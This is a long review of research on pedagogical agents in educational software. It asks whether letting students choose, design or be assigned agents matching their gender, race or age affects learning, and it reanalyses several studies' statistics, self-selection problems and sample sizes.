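Pupils seem to judge an agent's looks and its teaching by different standards. When Johnson and colleagues asked pupils why they preferred a male or a female tutor, 165 answers were about being alike or easy to relate to, and 75 were about understanding the material. When the question was about slow speech, 318 answers were about understanding and only 5 about being alike. Large majorities also wanted a relaxed tutor with a fun personality. A company that lets pupils choose an agent's face but not how fast it speaks leaves out a setting that many pupils believe affects how well they learn.

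Pupils still have preferences when none of the characters is a realistic person. Holz, Wendebourg and colleagues (2025), in *Design and User Preferences of Pedagogical Agents for an Intelligent Tutoring System*, offered German seventh-graders characters for a program that teaches English. The choices included a ninja squirrel, a detective frog, a robot, a phone booth and a Beefeater (a guard at the Tower of London). Pupils mostly explained their favourite by its looks, for example by calling it likable, cute, funny or the best drawn. They also wanted a character that could teach them something, and they most often credited the British-themed characters with speaking English well and knowing a lot.

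The researchers used these preferences to choose three characters for the program, then tested it with more than 600 seventh-graders over a school year. Pupils whose version had an agent and a new progress display did better on an English test after the first two or three weeks. For the rest of the year, the effects on both their English and their motivation were negative, even though pupils liked the agents. The trial tested the two additions together, so the progress display may have been to blame. Holz and colleagues suspect that the novelty wore off and that the problem was how the program presented the agent, how often and for how long.

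### Whether having a choice helps

Researchers test the value of choice by letting a randomly selected group of students choose an agent and assigning agents to the rest. The usual argument for choice comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel in control of what they do. Ozogul and colleagues add that students who pick their agent may feel partly responsible for the lesson's success and so try harder.

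Kim and Wei found that boys had more positive attitudes towards working with the program when they chose their agent, while girls had more positive attitudes when the program assigned one. Choosing did not affect how much either group learned. Self-determination theory does not predict that girls would prefer to have no choice, so this result should be replicated before designers act on it.

Ozogul and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Behrend and Thompson in which learners who chose the agent's appearance had higher self-efficacy.

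The main evidence that choice improves learning comes from the second experiment by Ozogul and colleagues, and it is weaker than it first appears. They randomly assigned 170 pupils to choose among the four agents and another 164 to receive one at random. On far-transfer questions, which required pupils to use what they had learned in new ways, those with a choice averaged 1.70 out of 3 and those without averaged 1.34, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly on the easier transfer questions or on the test as a whole, and pupils with a choice did not rate the program more highly.

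The figure of 1.70 gives equal weight to four groups of very different sizes:

| Agent the pupil chose | Pupils | Average far-transfer score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Young, own gender | 128 | 1.17 |
| Young, opposite gender | 16 | 1.69 |
| Older, own gender | 23 | 1.61 |
| Older, opposite gender | 3 | 2.33 |

The simple average of the four scores is 1.70, but it gives the three pupils in the last row as much weight as the 128 in the first. Weighting every pupil equally gives 1.30. The same calculation gives 1.34 for the pupils without a choice, whom the program had spread almost evenly over the four agents. A school deciding whether to let pupils choose needs to know how the average pupil would do, and by that measure choice made almost no difference. On the full test, the averages were 6.12 out of 9 with a choice and 6.18 without.

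A newer experiment also found no benefit. In *Choosing Your Digital Teacher* (2025), 87 university students in Germany watched an 18-minute video on lucid dreaming. Some chose a realistic human-like agent to present it, some were assigned one, and some heard the voice without seeing an agent. Students who chose did not score significantly higher on twelve multiple-choice questions or report more autonomy or motivation. With about 29 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, much larger than the effect that choosing an agent is likely to have. The autonomy result is more informative, because choice is supposed to affect students' feeling of control first. The paper suggests that the choice may have mattered too little to the students.

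Choices about the lesson itself may matter more than choices about the agent. *Impact of Content Domain and Preference on Pedagogical Agent Effectiveness* (Miller, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment by Freitag and Sullivan in which people said whether they wanted a basic or a comprehensive training program, and then received one of the two at random. Those who got the program they wanted scored higher and spent less time on it. A preference for more or less detail may reflect what a person already knows, so following it can improve the teaching. A preference for one face over another probably reflects less of what they know. People can also be wrong about what works for them. In another study that Miller cites, users tried five versions of a computer system and gave their highest ratings to the one they performed worst with.

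### Why students who choose a matching agent cannot show that matching works

Students who can choose their agent also tend to get one that resembles them. In the second experiment by Ozogul and colleagues, 89 per cent of the pupils who chose had an agent of their own gender, compared with 52 per cent of those who were assigned one. If a matching agent raised scores by one point, the pupils who chose would score about 0.37 points higher on average (0.89 − 0.52), even if choosing itself had no effect.

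Researchers can separate the effect of choosing an agent from the effect of having one that matches by pairing each student who chooses with a similar student who does not, and giving both the same agent. If a Hispanic girl picks the older woman, another Hispanic girl is assigned the older woman without being given a choice. The same number of students then have matching agents in each group, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from the choice.

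The benefit of resemblance is harder to measure. When students choose their own agents, those who pick a matching one may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their scores. Because of this self-selection, a difference in scores between the two groups may not be due to the agent.

For example, a class might have 50 beginners who will score 50 on a test and 50 advanced students who will score 70, whichever agent they have. If 40 of the beginners pick a matching agent because it makes them more comfortable, but only 10 of the advanced students do, the 50 students with matching agents will average (40 × 50 + 10 × 70) / 50 = 54. The other 50 will average (10 × 50 + 40 × 70) / 50 = 66. Matching agents will appear to lower scores by 12 points, although they had no effect on anyone's score.

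Self-selection probably affected the results of Ozogul and colleagues. Among pupils who chose their agent, the 19 who picked one of the opposite gender averaged 1.79 on far transfer, and the 151 who picked their own gender averaged 1.24. The pupils who picked the opposite gender were also about half a year older. Among pupils assigned an agent at random, the averages were 1.40 with an opposite-gender agent and 1.28 with a matching one, a difference that was not significant. Most of the apparent harm from matching therefore disappeared when pupils could not choose. Pupils who chose an older agent likewise knew more about circuits before the lesson.

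The same problem affects the best-known result in this literature. Moreno and Flowerday found that students who chose an agent of their own ethnicity remembered less, did worse on transfer and rated the program lower than students who chose an agent of a different ethnicity. They proposed that students who picked someone like themselves paid attention to the agent at the expense of the science. This fits the general worry that a face uses up limited working memory, and it would mean that letting students choose the agent they want can harm their learning.

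Distraction could explain the lower test scores, but it explains the lower ratings less well, since students absorbed in an agent might enjoy the program more. Self-selection could explain both the scores and the ratings. Students of colour more often picked agents of their own ethnicity, so they were probably over-represented among the students with matching agents. If they had arrived with less preparation in science, perhaps because they had attended poorer schools, the matching group would have scored lower and might have enjoyed the lesson less even if nobody was distracted. Eye-tracking could test the distraction account by measuring how long students look at matching and non-matching agents.

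A better design is to ask students what they want and then assign them a version at random. Miller did this to study whether students should have an agent at all. Participants first answered a survey about educational technology, including whether they would like to learn with the agent, and were then randomly assigned a lesson with or without it. Getting what they wanted had no significant effect on learning, motivation or perceived workload. But participants who wanted an agent differed on some measures from those who did not, whichever version they received. In a study that let students choose their version, this difference would have looked like an effect of the agent.

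The same method would work for race and gender. Researchers would record which agent each student prefers, then randomly give some students that agent and others a different one. Comparing students who preferred the same agent would show whether getting it helped. Comparing all the students who got a matching agent with all those who didn't would show whether resemblance helped, including for students who had not asked for a matching agent.

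## What students make when they design or customise an agent

Asking students to choose from a short menu shows which of those agents they like best, but not what they would have made for themselves. Some researchers have therefore asked students to build a character from a large set of parts or describe one in words. The character may resemble the student, a stereotype of the role, or neither. When a white man makes a white male scientist, researchers cannot tell whether he copied himself or the stereotype. Scientists designed by women and counsellors designed by men are more informative, because people usually associate those roles with the other gender.

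### Designing a scientist

Joy, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *Design-a-scientist avatar*, updated a classic task in which children draw a scientist on paper. In the original study, fewer than 1 per cent of children drew a woman; in more recent studies, about 28 per cent did. Paper drawings are poor evidence about race, because a child who leaves the face uncoloured may not have been thinking of a white scientist. Joy and colleagues replaced the paper with an app, which 371 undergraduates at a mostly white American university used in 2021 to choose a scientist's skin tone, eyes, hair, expression and clothes. The students then stated the scientist's gender and race.

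Most students made someone like themselves, with 86 per cent of women making a female scientist and 84 per cent of men making a male one. The women's choices go against the stereotype and differ sharply from an older study, in which more than 80 per cent of undergraduates' drawings of scientists showed men. Ideas about scientists may have changed since then, but the app may also have encouraged self-portraits, since choosing hair and eye colour on a screen is like making an avatar, and people usually make avatars to represent themselves.

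The results for race are less clear. Among Black students, 87 per cent made a scientist of their own race, as did 84 per cent of white students, 71 per cent of Asian students and 39 per cent of Latino students. Only about 16 participants were Black and 19 Latino, so the figures for those two groups are rough. Latino students made white scientists slightly more often than Latino ones. Joy and colleagues suggest that efforts to show more diverse scientists may have left Latino people out.

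Some designs matched neither the student nor the stereotype. About 13 per cent of white students made a Black scientist. Black scientists made up 17 per cent of all the designs, although only 4 per cent of the students were Black.

Students' beliefs also predicted their designs, though much less strongly than their own gender did. The odds of making a woman rather than a man were 6.4 to 1 among women (86.4 / 13.6) and 0.2 to 1 among men (16.5 / 83.5), a 32-fold difference. Students also rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that girls "should do well in STEM", and gave a separate rating for boys. Among students who gave the same rating for boys, a ten-point higher rating for girls predicted only about a third higher odds of making a woman. The word "should" is ambiguous, since students could agree because they expect girls to do well or because they hope girls will.

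Among the beliefs measured, awareness of discrimination best predicted the scientist's race. Students who were less aware of institutional discrimination, for example because they thought affirmative action was unfair to white people, were less likely to make a Black or Latino scientist. Each extra point of unawareness on a six-point scale was associated with 60 per cent lower odds of making a Black or Latino scientist rather than a white one. This is hard to explain if students were simply making the scientist they thought most typical, because someone who knows about discrimination should also know that Black scientists are relatively rare. It seems more likely that some students made the scientist they would like to see, so the task may measure values as well as stereotypes.

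Joy and colleagues also tested whether skin colour alone could identify a scientist's race. They split each of the app's 12 skin tones into hue (its place on the colour wheel), saturation (how intense it is) and brightness. Students tended to describe darker figures as Black (a correlation of −0.77 between brightness and that label) and brighter, less saturated ones as white. Hue was unrelated to race, and none of the three measures predicted which figures students called Latino. Researchers who guess race from skin colour would therefore miss most Latino characters, so asking the student who designed the character is safer.

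### Designing a counsellor

In *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design*, Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues (2023) asked 481 computing students at the University of Florida to design a virtual counsellor to support the mental health of someone "similar to them". Counselling differs from tutoring, and students may care more about who hears their worries than about who explains algebra to them. Even in therapy, a preference for a match is a poor guide to whether it helps. The researchers cite a meta-analysis in which patients preferred therapists of their own race but generally did no better with them.

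The students first described the counsellor they wanted, without seeing any faces. Of these students, 73 per cent asked for a counsellor of their own gender, but men did this much less often than women. The table compares their choices with those in the scientist study.

| Designers | Role | Gender usually associated with the role | Made or requested their own gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Scientist | Male | 86% |
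| Men | Scientist | Male | 84% |
| Women | Counsellor | Female | 90% |
| Men | Counsellor | Female | 62% |

If students only copied themselves, the four percentages should be about the same. Men asked for a male counsellor much less often than they made a male scientist, which suggests that the role influenced them too. The published totals imply that nearly a third of the men asked for a female counsellor, while at most five or so of the 182 women asked for a male one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different students and instructions. A better test would have the same students design both a scientist and a counsellor, since students who only copied themselves would design the same person for both roles.

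Students chose the counsellor's age to suit the role more than to match their own age. Two-thirds wanted a counsellor more than five years older than themselves, and the average age requested was 28.6. Some explained that an older counsellor would have more experience.

### Measuring ethnic overlap

Students could tick several ethnic groups for themselves and several for the counsellor, so a simple count of matches would miss partial ones. Feijóo-García and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of groups that two lists share by the number that appear on either list:

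overlap = groups on both lists / groups on at least one list

If a student ticks Asian and white for herself but only Asian for her counsellor, they share one group out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap is 1 if she ticks both groups for the counsellor and 0 if she ticks only Black.

The index was 0.62 for the counsellors that students described. The students then chose their favourite male and favourite female face from a commercial catalogue of 12 men and 15 women, and said what ethnicity each face appeared to have. The index fell to 0.44 for the male faces and 0.33 for the female faces.

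Some overlap would occur even if students paid no attention to their own ethnicity. If the counsellors had the same ethnic mix as the students and each student got one at random, the index would be roughly 0.3. The index was well above that level for the described counsellors, somewhat above it for the male faces, and barely above it for the female faces. The true baseline depends on how popular each face was with everyone, so this is only a rough guide.

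The results also varied between groups, and often between male and female faces within the same group.

| Students (number) | Favourite male face matched | Favourite female face matched |
|---|---|---|
| Asian (217) | 55% | 55% |
| White (202) | 54% | 43% |
| Latin American (100) | 33% | 77% |
| Black (28) | 68% | 32% |
| Middle Eastern or North African (14) | 21% | 14% |

Feijóo-García and colleagues suggest that students' general preference for female counsellors may have made ethnicity matter less for the female faces. That could explain the results for Black students, but not those for Latin American students, who matched far more often with female faces. The catalogue of faces more likely explains their choices. Its most popular female face, the favourite of 159 students, looked Latin American to nearly everyone who chose it, and at least 71 of those students were not Latin American.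 None of the four most popular male faces looked Latin American to the students who chose them. Latin American students may have wanted a match equally for male and female faces but found an appealing one only among the female faces.

Designing the counsellor did not make it more persuasive. At least four days later, 240 of the students watched a counsellor recommend keeping a gratitude journal. Some saw the one they had designed, and others saw a ready-made woman. With the ready-made counsellor, students' intention to keep the journal rose by an average of 0.24, where 1 is the largest possible increase. With the student's own design, it rose by 0.24 when the counsellor described its designer and by 0.20 when it did not. These differences could easily be due to chance.

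### Customising a character in a programming course

In *How Character Customization Affects Learning in Computational Thinking*, Lin, Parmar and colleagues (2017) studied customisation in a real course, where 36 pupils aged 11 to 13 learned programming over seven one-hour sessions by writing dances for an on-screen character. Half of the pupils, chosen at random, spent about five minutes customising the character, and the rest received a ready-made one. The options included 12 skin tones, 12 hairstyles, 12 hair colours and a range of clothes, all for the same androgynous child's body.

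Most customised characters looked broadly like their makers. Of the 17 pupils who let the researchers photograph them with their characters, 15 had made one of their own gender and 13 had chosen a similar skin colour, but only 6 had matched their own hairstyle. The gender and skin colour figures are weaker evidence of self-copying than they appear, because 32 of the 36 pupils in the whole study were girls and 26 were white. If every pupil had made a white girl, about 89 per cent would have matched in gender and 72 per cent in race, close to the 88 and 76 per cent in the photographs. The pupils' own answers are better evidence. Customisers gave higher ratings for how much the character felt like themselves, though their average was only 4.2, against 2.3 for the others.

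Lin and colleagues found that students who customised an agent improved more than the others on questions that tested whether they remembered and understood the concepts, but not on questions about applying the concepts or analysing a program. Both groups began with an average of 8 per cent on the remembering and understanding questions. Customisers rose to 33 per cent and the others to 19. If customising had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons. But the researchers compared the groups on six categories of question, so the chance of at least one such gap was up to 9 per cent. The result is promising but needs replication in a larger course.

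The finding also may not apply to tutors. The pupils told the character what to do, and when the researchers asked who it was meant to be, none of them chose "a teacher". One pupil described the character as a student and themselves as its coach. Dressing a dancer for five minutes could make a pupil care more about the program she writes for it, but customising a tutor would only change who explains the program to her.

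### What students ask for in their own words

People who describe an agent in writing often base it on a particular person or relationship. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 Chinese adults, most of them students, used open text boxes to create 118 chatbot characters for emotional support. They could add an emoji as a face and pick from 70 voices. They made friends, former partners, a beloved dog, Schubert, Sartre and versions of themselves. One student under academic pressure made a copy of her PhD supervisor to work out what the supervisor expected of her. She could not have made that character by choosing from a list of genders and races. The variety is partly due to the instructions, which encouraged participants to be creative.

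School pupils now build chatbots too, but there is little evidence about the gender or race they give the chatbots. Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Middle School Students' Dialogue and Behaviors during Collaborative AI Chatbot Development*, recorded the gender and race of pupils who built science chatbots, but studied how the pupils worked together. *Combining Log Data and Collaborative Dialogue Features to Predict Project Quality* (2025) measured the quality of projects made with the same software, which let pupils adjust the chatbot's voice. Such studies could easily also compare the voices that girls and boys choose.

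More is known about the manner that pupils give their chatbots. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots, using sliders to set confidence, formality, assertiveness and openness about limitations. They made chatbots for school subjects more formal and more open about their limitations than chatbots for hobbies. The formality fits a common idea of how teachers behave, but the openness is not an obvious part of any stereotype. Pupils aged 10 to 13 set higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18, though these groups had only 24 and 15 pupils. The youngest pupils could upload a picture of a toy to represent the chatbot, which let them avoid human gender and race.

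Interviews suggest that students care a great deal about how an agent behaves. In *Exploring the Design of Pedagogical Agent Roles in Collaborative STEM+C Learning*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues interviewed three students and two teachers who had used C2STEM, a program for learning physics by writing simulations. The students wanted an agent posing as a fellow student to give hints but not answers, reassure them and let them decide when it stepped in. One thought it would be "embarrassing to get called out" by an agent for working badly with a partner. The interviewers asked how an agent should notice and respond to problems, so the students may have cared about its appearance even though they didn't mention it.

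*Centering Youth Perspectives in Agent Design* (Srivastava, Burriss and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study in the same program, in which 16 pupils were asked about a text-based agent. Several groups wanted to choose the tone of its feedback, and one explained that an angry student does not want "fake encouragement". But the groups that commented on emotion detection all opposed it. They were willing to tell the agent what they wanted but did not want it to infer this by watching them. A student might likewise want to choose a matching tutor but object to a company assigning one.

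University students who discussed gender directly disagreed about what they wanted. Markelius, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation*, held a design session with four disabled students at Cambridge about robots that might help them study or ask for support. The group generally preferred robots without an obvious gender or age, and one student objected that there were already too many female AI assistants. But another comment was that a robot of one's own gender might feel "more approachable, like a friend". Someone also expressed a flattering stereotype about women, saying they would trust a female robot more to direct them to services because she would seem to know what she was doing.

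In an earlier session, a student of colour who was also trans and queer worried that a robot's advice would come from sources written by white men. Changing the robot's face would not address that worry. Markelius and colleagues spoke to too few students to show how common these opinions are, but the disagreement among four students is a reason not to assume that all students of one group want the same agent.

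### Whether customisation loosens stereotypes

Customisation can weaken the usual association between a role and a gender. Most of the women in the scientist study designed a woman, so a program that let women design their own science tutor would probably give most of them a female one. Men would be much less likely to get one. In the study, 16 per cent of the men designed a woman, whereas 59 per cent would get one if each received a design picked at random from the whole group. Letting boys design their own tutors is therefore an unreliable way to show them women as scientists.

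A design can also go against one stereotype while repeating another. A female engineer with heavy make-up goes against the stereotype of engineers but fits the stereotype of women. Feijóo-García and colleagues describe earlier research in which computing students used hair, make-up and facial features in stereotyped ways to make virtual people look male or female. The students had no consistent way of making a virtual person look non-binary.

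Small details can affect what others infer from a character. For *AI Avatars in Learning Scenarios*, Zellner, Galler and colleagues (2026) showed 43 students a male and a female avatar. The students mostly guessed that the woman worked in teaching, counselling or health, and more often guessed that the man had a technical, administrative or police job. The researchers then gave both avatars similar clothes and eye colours, changed some facial features and the man's hair, and framed both in the same way. When 32 other students saw the new versions, the avatars' gender no longer had a significant effect on the guesses. With so few students, the study could have missed a smaller effect, and it is unclear which change mattered. The researchers also warn that a teacher avatar might lose credibility if learners personalise it, but they did not test this.

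The catalogue limits what we can infer about students from any of these designs. When the Florida students moved from describing a counsellor to choosing a face, their ethnic overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.44 or less within a half-hour session. Their preferences are unlikely to have changed that quickly. A finished face combines ethnicity with age, expression and clothing, and students most often said they chose a face because it looked friendly. Someone who wanted a friendly Middle Eastern man may have had to give up one of those features.

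Separate parts reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the scientist app, eight of the 12 skin tones had a brightness of 83 per cent or more, and the next brightest was 56 per cent. A student who imagined a scientist with medium-brown skin had to make the figure lighter or darker than intended. The dance program had more varied parts, but one pupil still complained that they had tried and failed to make the character look like them. A researcher who saw only the finished character might have concluded that the pupil wanted to look like someone else.

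## Experiments that assign students a matching or non-matching agent

Randomly assigning students a matching or non-matching agent rules out self-selection. In experiments that did this, matching rarely made a detectable difference to test scores. It sometimes changed how students rated an agent, though not always for the better. One experiment found large gains in learning, but its two agents were a young woman and a flying robot, so gender may not have been the reason. Most of the experiments were too small to detect a benefit of realistic size.

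### Matching race and gender for adult learners

Baylor and Kim (2003), in *The Role of Gender and Ethnicity in Pedagogical Agent Perception*, randomly assigned 139 students to a Black or white agent who was either male or female. According to Ozogul and colleagues, the students were trainee teachers learning about instructional design. Both Black and white students found agents of their own race more engaging and affable. But students with a matching agent did not learn more and were no more satisfied with their performance. Students with a male agent were more satisfied than those with a female one, which is a main effect of the agent's gender rather than a matching effect.

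Publicity about these experiments can exaggerate the role of appearance. NC State's press release *Just Like Me* (2011) claims in its headline that online training helpers are more effective when they resemble students. It describes an experiment by Tara Behrend and Lori Foster Thompson in which 257 people took an online course with a computerised trainer. Participants reported being more engaged when the trainer's picture matched both their race and gender. Yet the researchers conclude in their abstract, printed below the press release, that "appearance similarity had few effects". Ozogul and colleagues add that matching gender alone did not help, that matching ethnicity made people rate the trainer as less useful, and that neither significantly affected learning.

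The improvement in learning came from matching the trainer's feedback style to the participant's. Some people judge a performance against the group, for example by telling a learner that she is in the top 10 per cent. Others judge it against the learner's own earlier results. Participants scored higher on a knowledge test, and liked the trainer more, when it gave feedback the way they would have. A tutoring program could let students choose between the two styles without needing information about their race or gender.

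Participants also liked the trainer more when they believed its feedback style resembled theirs, whether or not it did. Behrend and Thompson conclude that perceived similarity matters more than actual similarity. This conclusion is less certain than the finding about feedback, because the researchers could not randomly assign people's beliefs. Someone who already likes a trainer may decide that it is similar to them.

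### Matching gender for school pupils

In their first experiment, Ozogul and colleagues randomly assigned 197 middle-school pupils an agent of their own or the opposite gender. The agents, a boy and a girl of about the pupils' age, gave the same short lesson on electric circuits with the same gestures. The table groups the results by agent.

| Pupils | Measure | Girl agent | Boy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
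| Girls (109) | Test score (out of 13) | 10.58 | 9.94 |
| Boys (88) | Test score (out of 13) | 10.22 | 10.43 |
| Girls | Rating of the program (0 to 4) | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Boys | Rating of the program (0 to 4) | 2.95 | 2.66 |

Pupils with a matching agent averaged 10.51 on the test and the others averaged 10.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published standard errors imply a benefit of 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.41.

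Girls and boys both rated the program higher when the female agent taught it, by about the same amount, although the boys' difference was not significant on its own. Ozogul and colleagues describe the girls' ratings as a benefit of matching. They report an interaction because they classified each pupil's agent as matching or opposite rather than as female or male. The female agent was a match for girls and a mismatch for boys, so its popularity made matching appear to help girls and hurt boys. Across both groups, matching made almost no difference to the average rating, which was 2.67 with a matching agent and 2.64 with an opposite one.

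The pupils also wrote down what they liked most and least about the program. Of the 101 with an opposite-gender agent, 25 named its difficulty as the worst feature, compared with 13 of the 96 with a matching agent. This may mean that a matching agent makes a lesson feel easier, though the two groups' ratings of difficulty did not differ significantly. The researchers made about 55 comparisons of this kind, and five were statistically significant, where two or three would be expected by chance.

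Circuits are a stereotypically male subject, and this stereotype could hide a matching effect because girls might like a girl agent more but trust a boy agent more on engineering. Ozogul and colleagues cite an experiment by Arroyo and colleagues (2009) that fits this explanation. Female students in high school and university learned more, and had better attitudes towards mathematics, after working with a male companion than with a female one.

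To avoid this problem, Kervellec, Jamet and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of Gender Similarity Between Animated Pedagogical Agents and Young Learners*, gave 47 children a task with no strong link to either gender. The children had a better opinion of agents of their own gender, but they were more engaged in the task when the agent was of the opposite gender. Both results are tentative because there were only about a dozen children for each pairing of child and agent. If both hold up, the similarity-attraction hypothesis will be harder to use to predict learning, because the children were less engaged with the agents they liked more.

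### A young woman and a drone

The largest reported effects come from virtual reality. Makransky, Wismer and Mayer (2019), in *A gender matching effect in learning with pedagogical agents*, randomly assigned 66 pupils, half of them girls, to a lesson on laboratory safety with either Marie, an animated young scientist, or a hovering robotic drone. Big Think reports that the pupils were seventh and eighth graders at a Danish school for science talent. Girls did better with Marie, and boys with the drone. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

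| Outcome | Girls' advantage with Marie | Boys' advantage with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during the lesson | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Retention | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Transfer | 1.03 | 0.23 |

Makransky and colleagues predicted that Marie would be a role model for girls and the drone a role model for boys. But no pupil had a male human agent, and Marie and the drone differed in many ways besides gender, such as whether the agent was human and whether it belonged to the profession the lesson was about. Girls may have learned better from a person than from a machine, whatever the person's gender.

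In VRScout's *Study Finds Female & Male Students Prefer Different VR Instructors*, Makransky suggests that the boys' results came from the drone having some of the qualities of a superhero and resembling characters they know from computer games. This explanation also has little to do with shared gender. If it is right, a girl who plays the same games might do well with the drone too. A better test of gender would compare Marie with an equally young male scientist in the same laboratory. Adding a drone with a female voice and another with a male voice would show whether gender matters when the agent is not human.

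The small sample also makes the size of the effects doubtful. With 66 pupils, an average matching effect has to reach about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, an experiment of this size could find a significant effect only by greatly overestimating it. Averaged over girls and boys, the reported effects range from 0.56 to 0.70, which is more than the 0.42 that the largest synthesis found for giving school pupils an agent at all. The boys' results are particularly uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for their advantage of 0.41 during the lesson runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.1.

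### One chemistry lesson with six agents

Zhao and colleagues came much closer to changing only the agent's race and gender. They randomly assigned 229 undergraduates at a Californian university to seven versions of a nine-minute video lesson on chemical bonds, with 32 to 34 students per version. One version was the original film of a white woman lecturing, and in the other six a three-dimensional agent replaced her. The researchers applied her filmed movements to every agent and used the same script and slides throughout. They chose agents whose race and gender people had recognised accurately in an earlier study.

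| Instructor | Retention (out of 10) | Transfer (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 7.81 | 3.69 |
| Asian man | 6.82 | 3.61 |
| Black woman | 7.30 | 4.03 |
| Black man | 7.28 | 3.50 |
| White woman | 6.85 | 3.71 |
| White man | 7.06 | 3.97 |
| Filmed lecturer | 7.06 | 3.24 |

Neither the agent's race, nor its gender, nor any combination of the two significantly affected retention or transfer. The retention scores of the best and worst groups differed by 0.47 standard deviations, about as much as chance alone would produce with seven groups of this size.

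Matching the agent's gender to the student's made no significant difference to scores on either test, to students' emotions or to their ratings of the agent. If the groups taught by agents had the same balance of women and men as the whole sample, the average effect of matching on retention was probably no larger than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

The agents' voices complicate the comparison between genders, because the female agents used the lecturer's own recording and the male agents used the same recording converted to a male voice by software. Students rated the female agents higher on several scales, perhaps partly because the unconverted voice sounded more natural. The difference in voices should not create a false matching effect, but it could hide a real one if the converted voice made the male agents unconvincing, since male students would then have had no proper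 match.

The results for race are harder to interpret because many students had no chance of a match. The largest ethnic group in the sample was Hispanic, with 72 students, and none of the agents was Hispanic. Only five students were Black. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared Asian students with everyone else, and white students with everyone else, on eight outcomes each. Race matching did not affect test scores in either comparison. Three of the results for ratings and emotions stood out:

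- **Credibility:** Asian students gave Asian agents an average of 5.57, white agents 4.93 and Black agents 4.53. Other students made no significant distinction.
- **Positive emotion:** white students averaged 2.64 out of 5 with white agents, 2.54 with Black agents and 2.17 with Asian agents. Other students felt least positive with white agents.
- **Engagement:** white students found Black agents the most engaging, at 4.74, followed by white agents at 4.23 and Asian agents at 3.82. Other students found Asian agents the most engaging.

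Zhao and colleagues call this limited evidence for race matching, which seems to overstate it. The interactions for credibility and positive emotion both have a p-value of about 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Only the interaction for engagement is significant, and there white students favoured Black agents over white ones. Even if race matching had no effect, 16 independent comparisons would have a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

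### How many students a test of race matching needs

Zhao and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 231 students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting medium-sized differences among the seven versions, and they nearly reached that number. But the calculation was for comparisons among all the students, and researchers have to look for a matching effect within smaller groups. Only 42 white students had an agent, or about 14 for each agent race.

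With two groups of 14, the standard error of the difference is √(1/14 + 1/14) = 0.38 standard deviations. The observed difference must be about twice that, or roughly 0.75, to be statistically significant. If white agents raised white students' scores by half a standard deviation, which would be a very large benefit, the difference would be significant in only about a quarter of such experiments.

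The number of students needed for each agent is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the true difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold. When d is 0.5, the formula gives 63, and a small correction raises this to 64.

| True difference (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting it with 14 students per agent | Students needed per agent for an 80% chance |
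|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 64 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 394 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1,571 |

To detect a difference of half a standard deviation separately among Asian, Black and white students, each with three agent races, researchers would need 64 students in each of nine groups, or 576 in total. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 14,000. That number falls to about 3,500 if they pool all the students and compare those who have a matching agent with those who do not. But pooling works best when matching helps every group equally, and research on human teachers suggests that it does not.

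The shortage of Black students is the most serious gap, because the best evidence that human teachers help students of their own race concerns Black students in American schools. Five Black students spread over seven versions of a lesson are too few to test the effect of matching. Baylor and Kim compared Black and white students, but with 139 students in four groups, they could also have missed any benefit of a realistic size.

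### Trainers with the learner's own face

Matching might also fail because learners do not see themselves in an agent who merely shares their gender or race. Traulsen randomly assigned 218 adults, either under 40 or at least 60, to a video with an AI-animated presenter who was young or old and male or female. Sharing the presenter's age or gender did not make them identify with the presenter more, find the topic more interesting or learn more. *User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style* (2025) also found no significant effects in an experiment on learning with a chatbot. Interviews with 29 people afterwards pointed to possible obstacles to seeing oneself in a digital agent.

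Virtual reality allows a much closer resemblance, because a trainer can have the learner's own face. *The effect of gender on emotional reactions and perceptions* (Kleinlogel, Schmid Mast and Renier, 2024) combined three studies of 310 students at a Swiss university. The researchers photographed every student and built virtual doubles for about half of them, chosen at random. The rest met a virtual stranger of their own gender. Before any training began, students looked at the virtual person through a headset for two minutes and rated it.

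Students identified only slightly more with an agent modeled on their own face than with one that looked like a stranger. The averages on a five-point scale were 2.97 for the double and 2.62 for the stranger. A drawn agent that is merely of the same race as the student will probably increase identification even less. The doubles were imperfect, though, because the software could not reproduce students' hair.

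Students reported more negative emotions, such as feeling disturbed or anxious, with a double than with a stranger. Women also rated their double 1.47 points less warm and 0.71 points less competent than the stranger, on ten-point scales. Men rated the two about equally on both scales but felt more positive emotions with the double. Kleinlogel and colleagues suggest that women look at their own appearance more critically, and the missing hair may have mattered more to them.

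The choice of strangers could also explain why women and men responded differently to doubles. All the women in the comparison group met the same female stranger, and all the men met the same male one. The published coefficients imply that women rated their stranger about 1.1 points warmer than men rated theirs, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference in how they responded to doubles. The female stranger may have had an unusually friendly face. Using several strangers of each gender would test this explanation.

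Doubles seem to help with some kinds of training. In experiments by Fox and Bailenson (2009), which Kleinlogel and colleagues summarise, people watched a virtual figure exercise and saw its body change as a result. They then exercised more if the figure was their own double than if it was a stranger. This fits Bandura's theory well, because the double demonstrates an action and its reward, which a double that only explains chemical bonds would not do.

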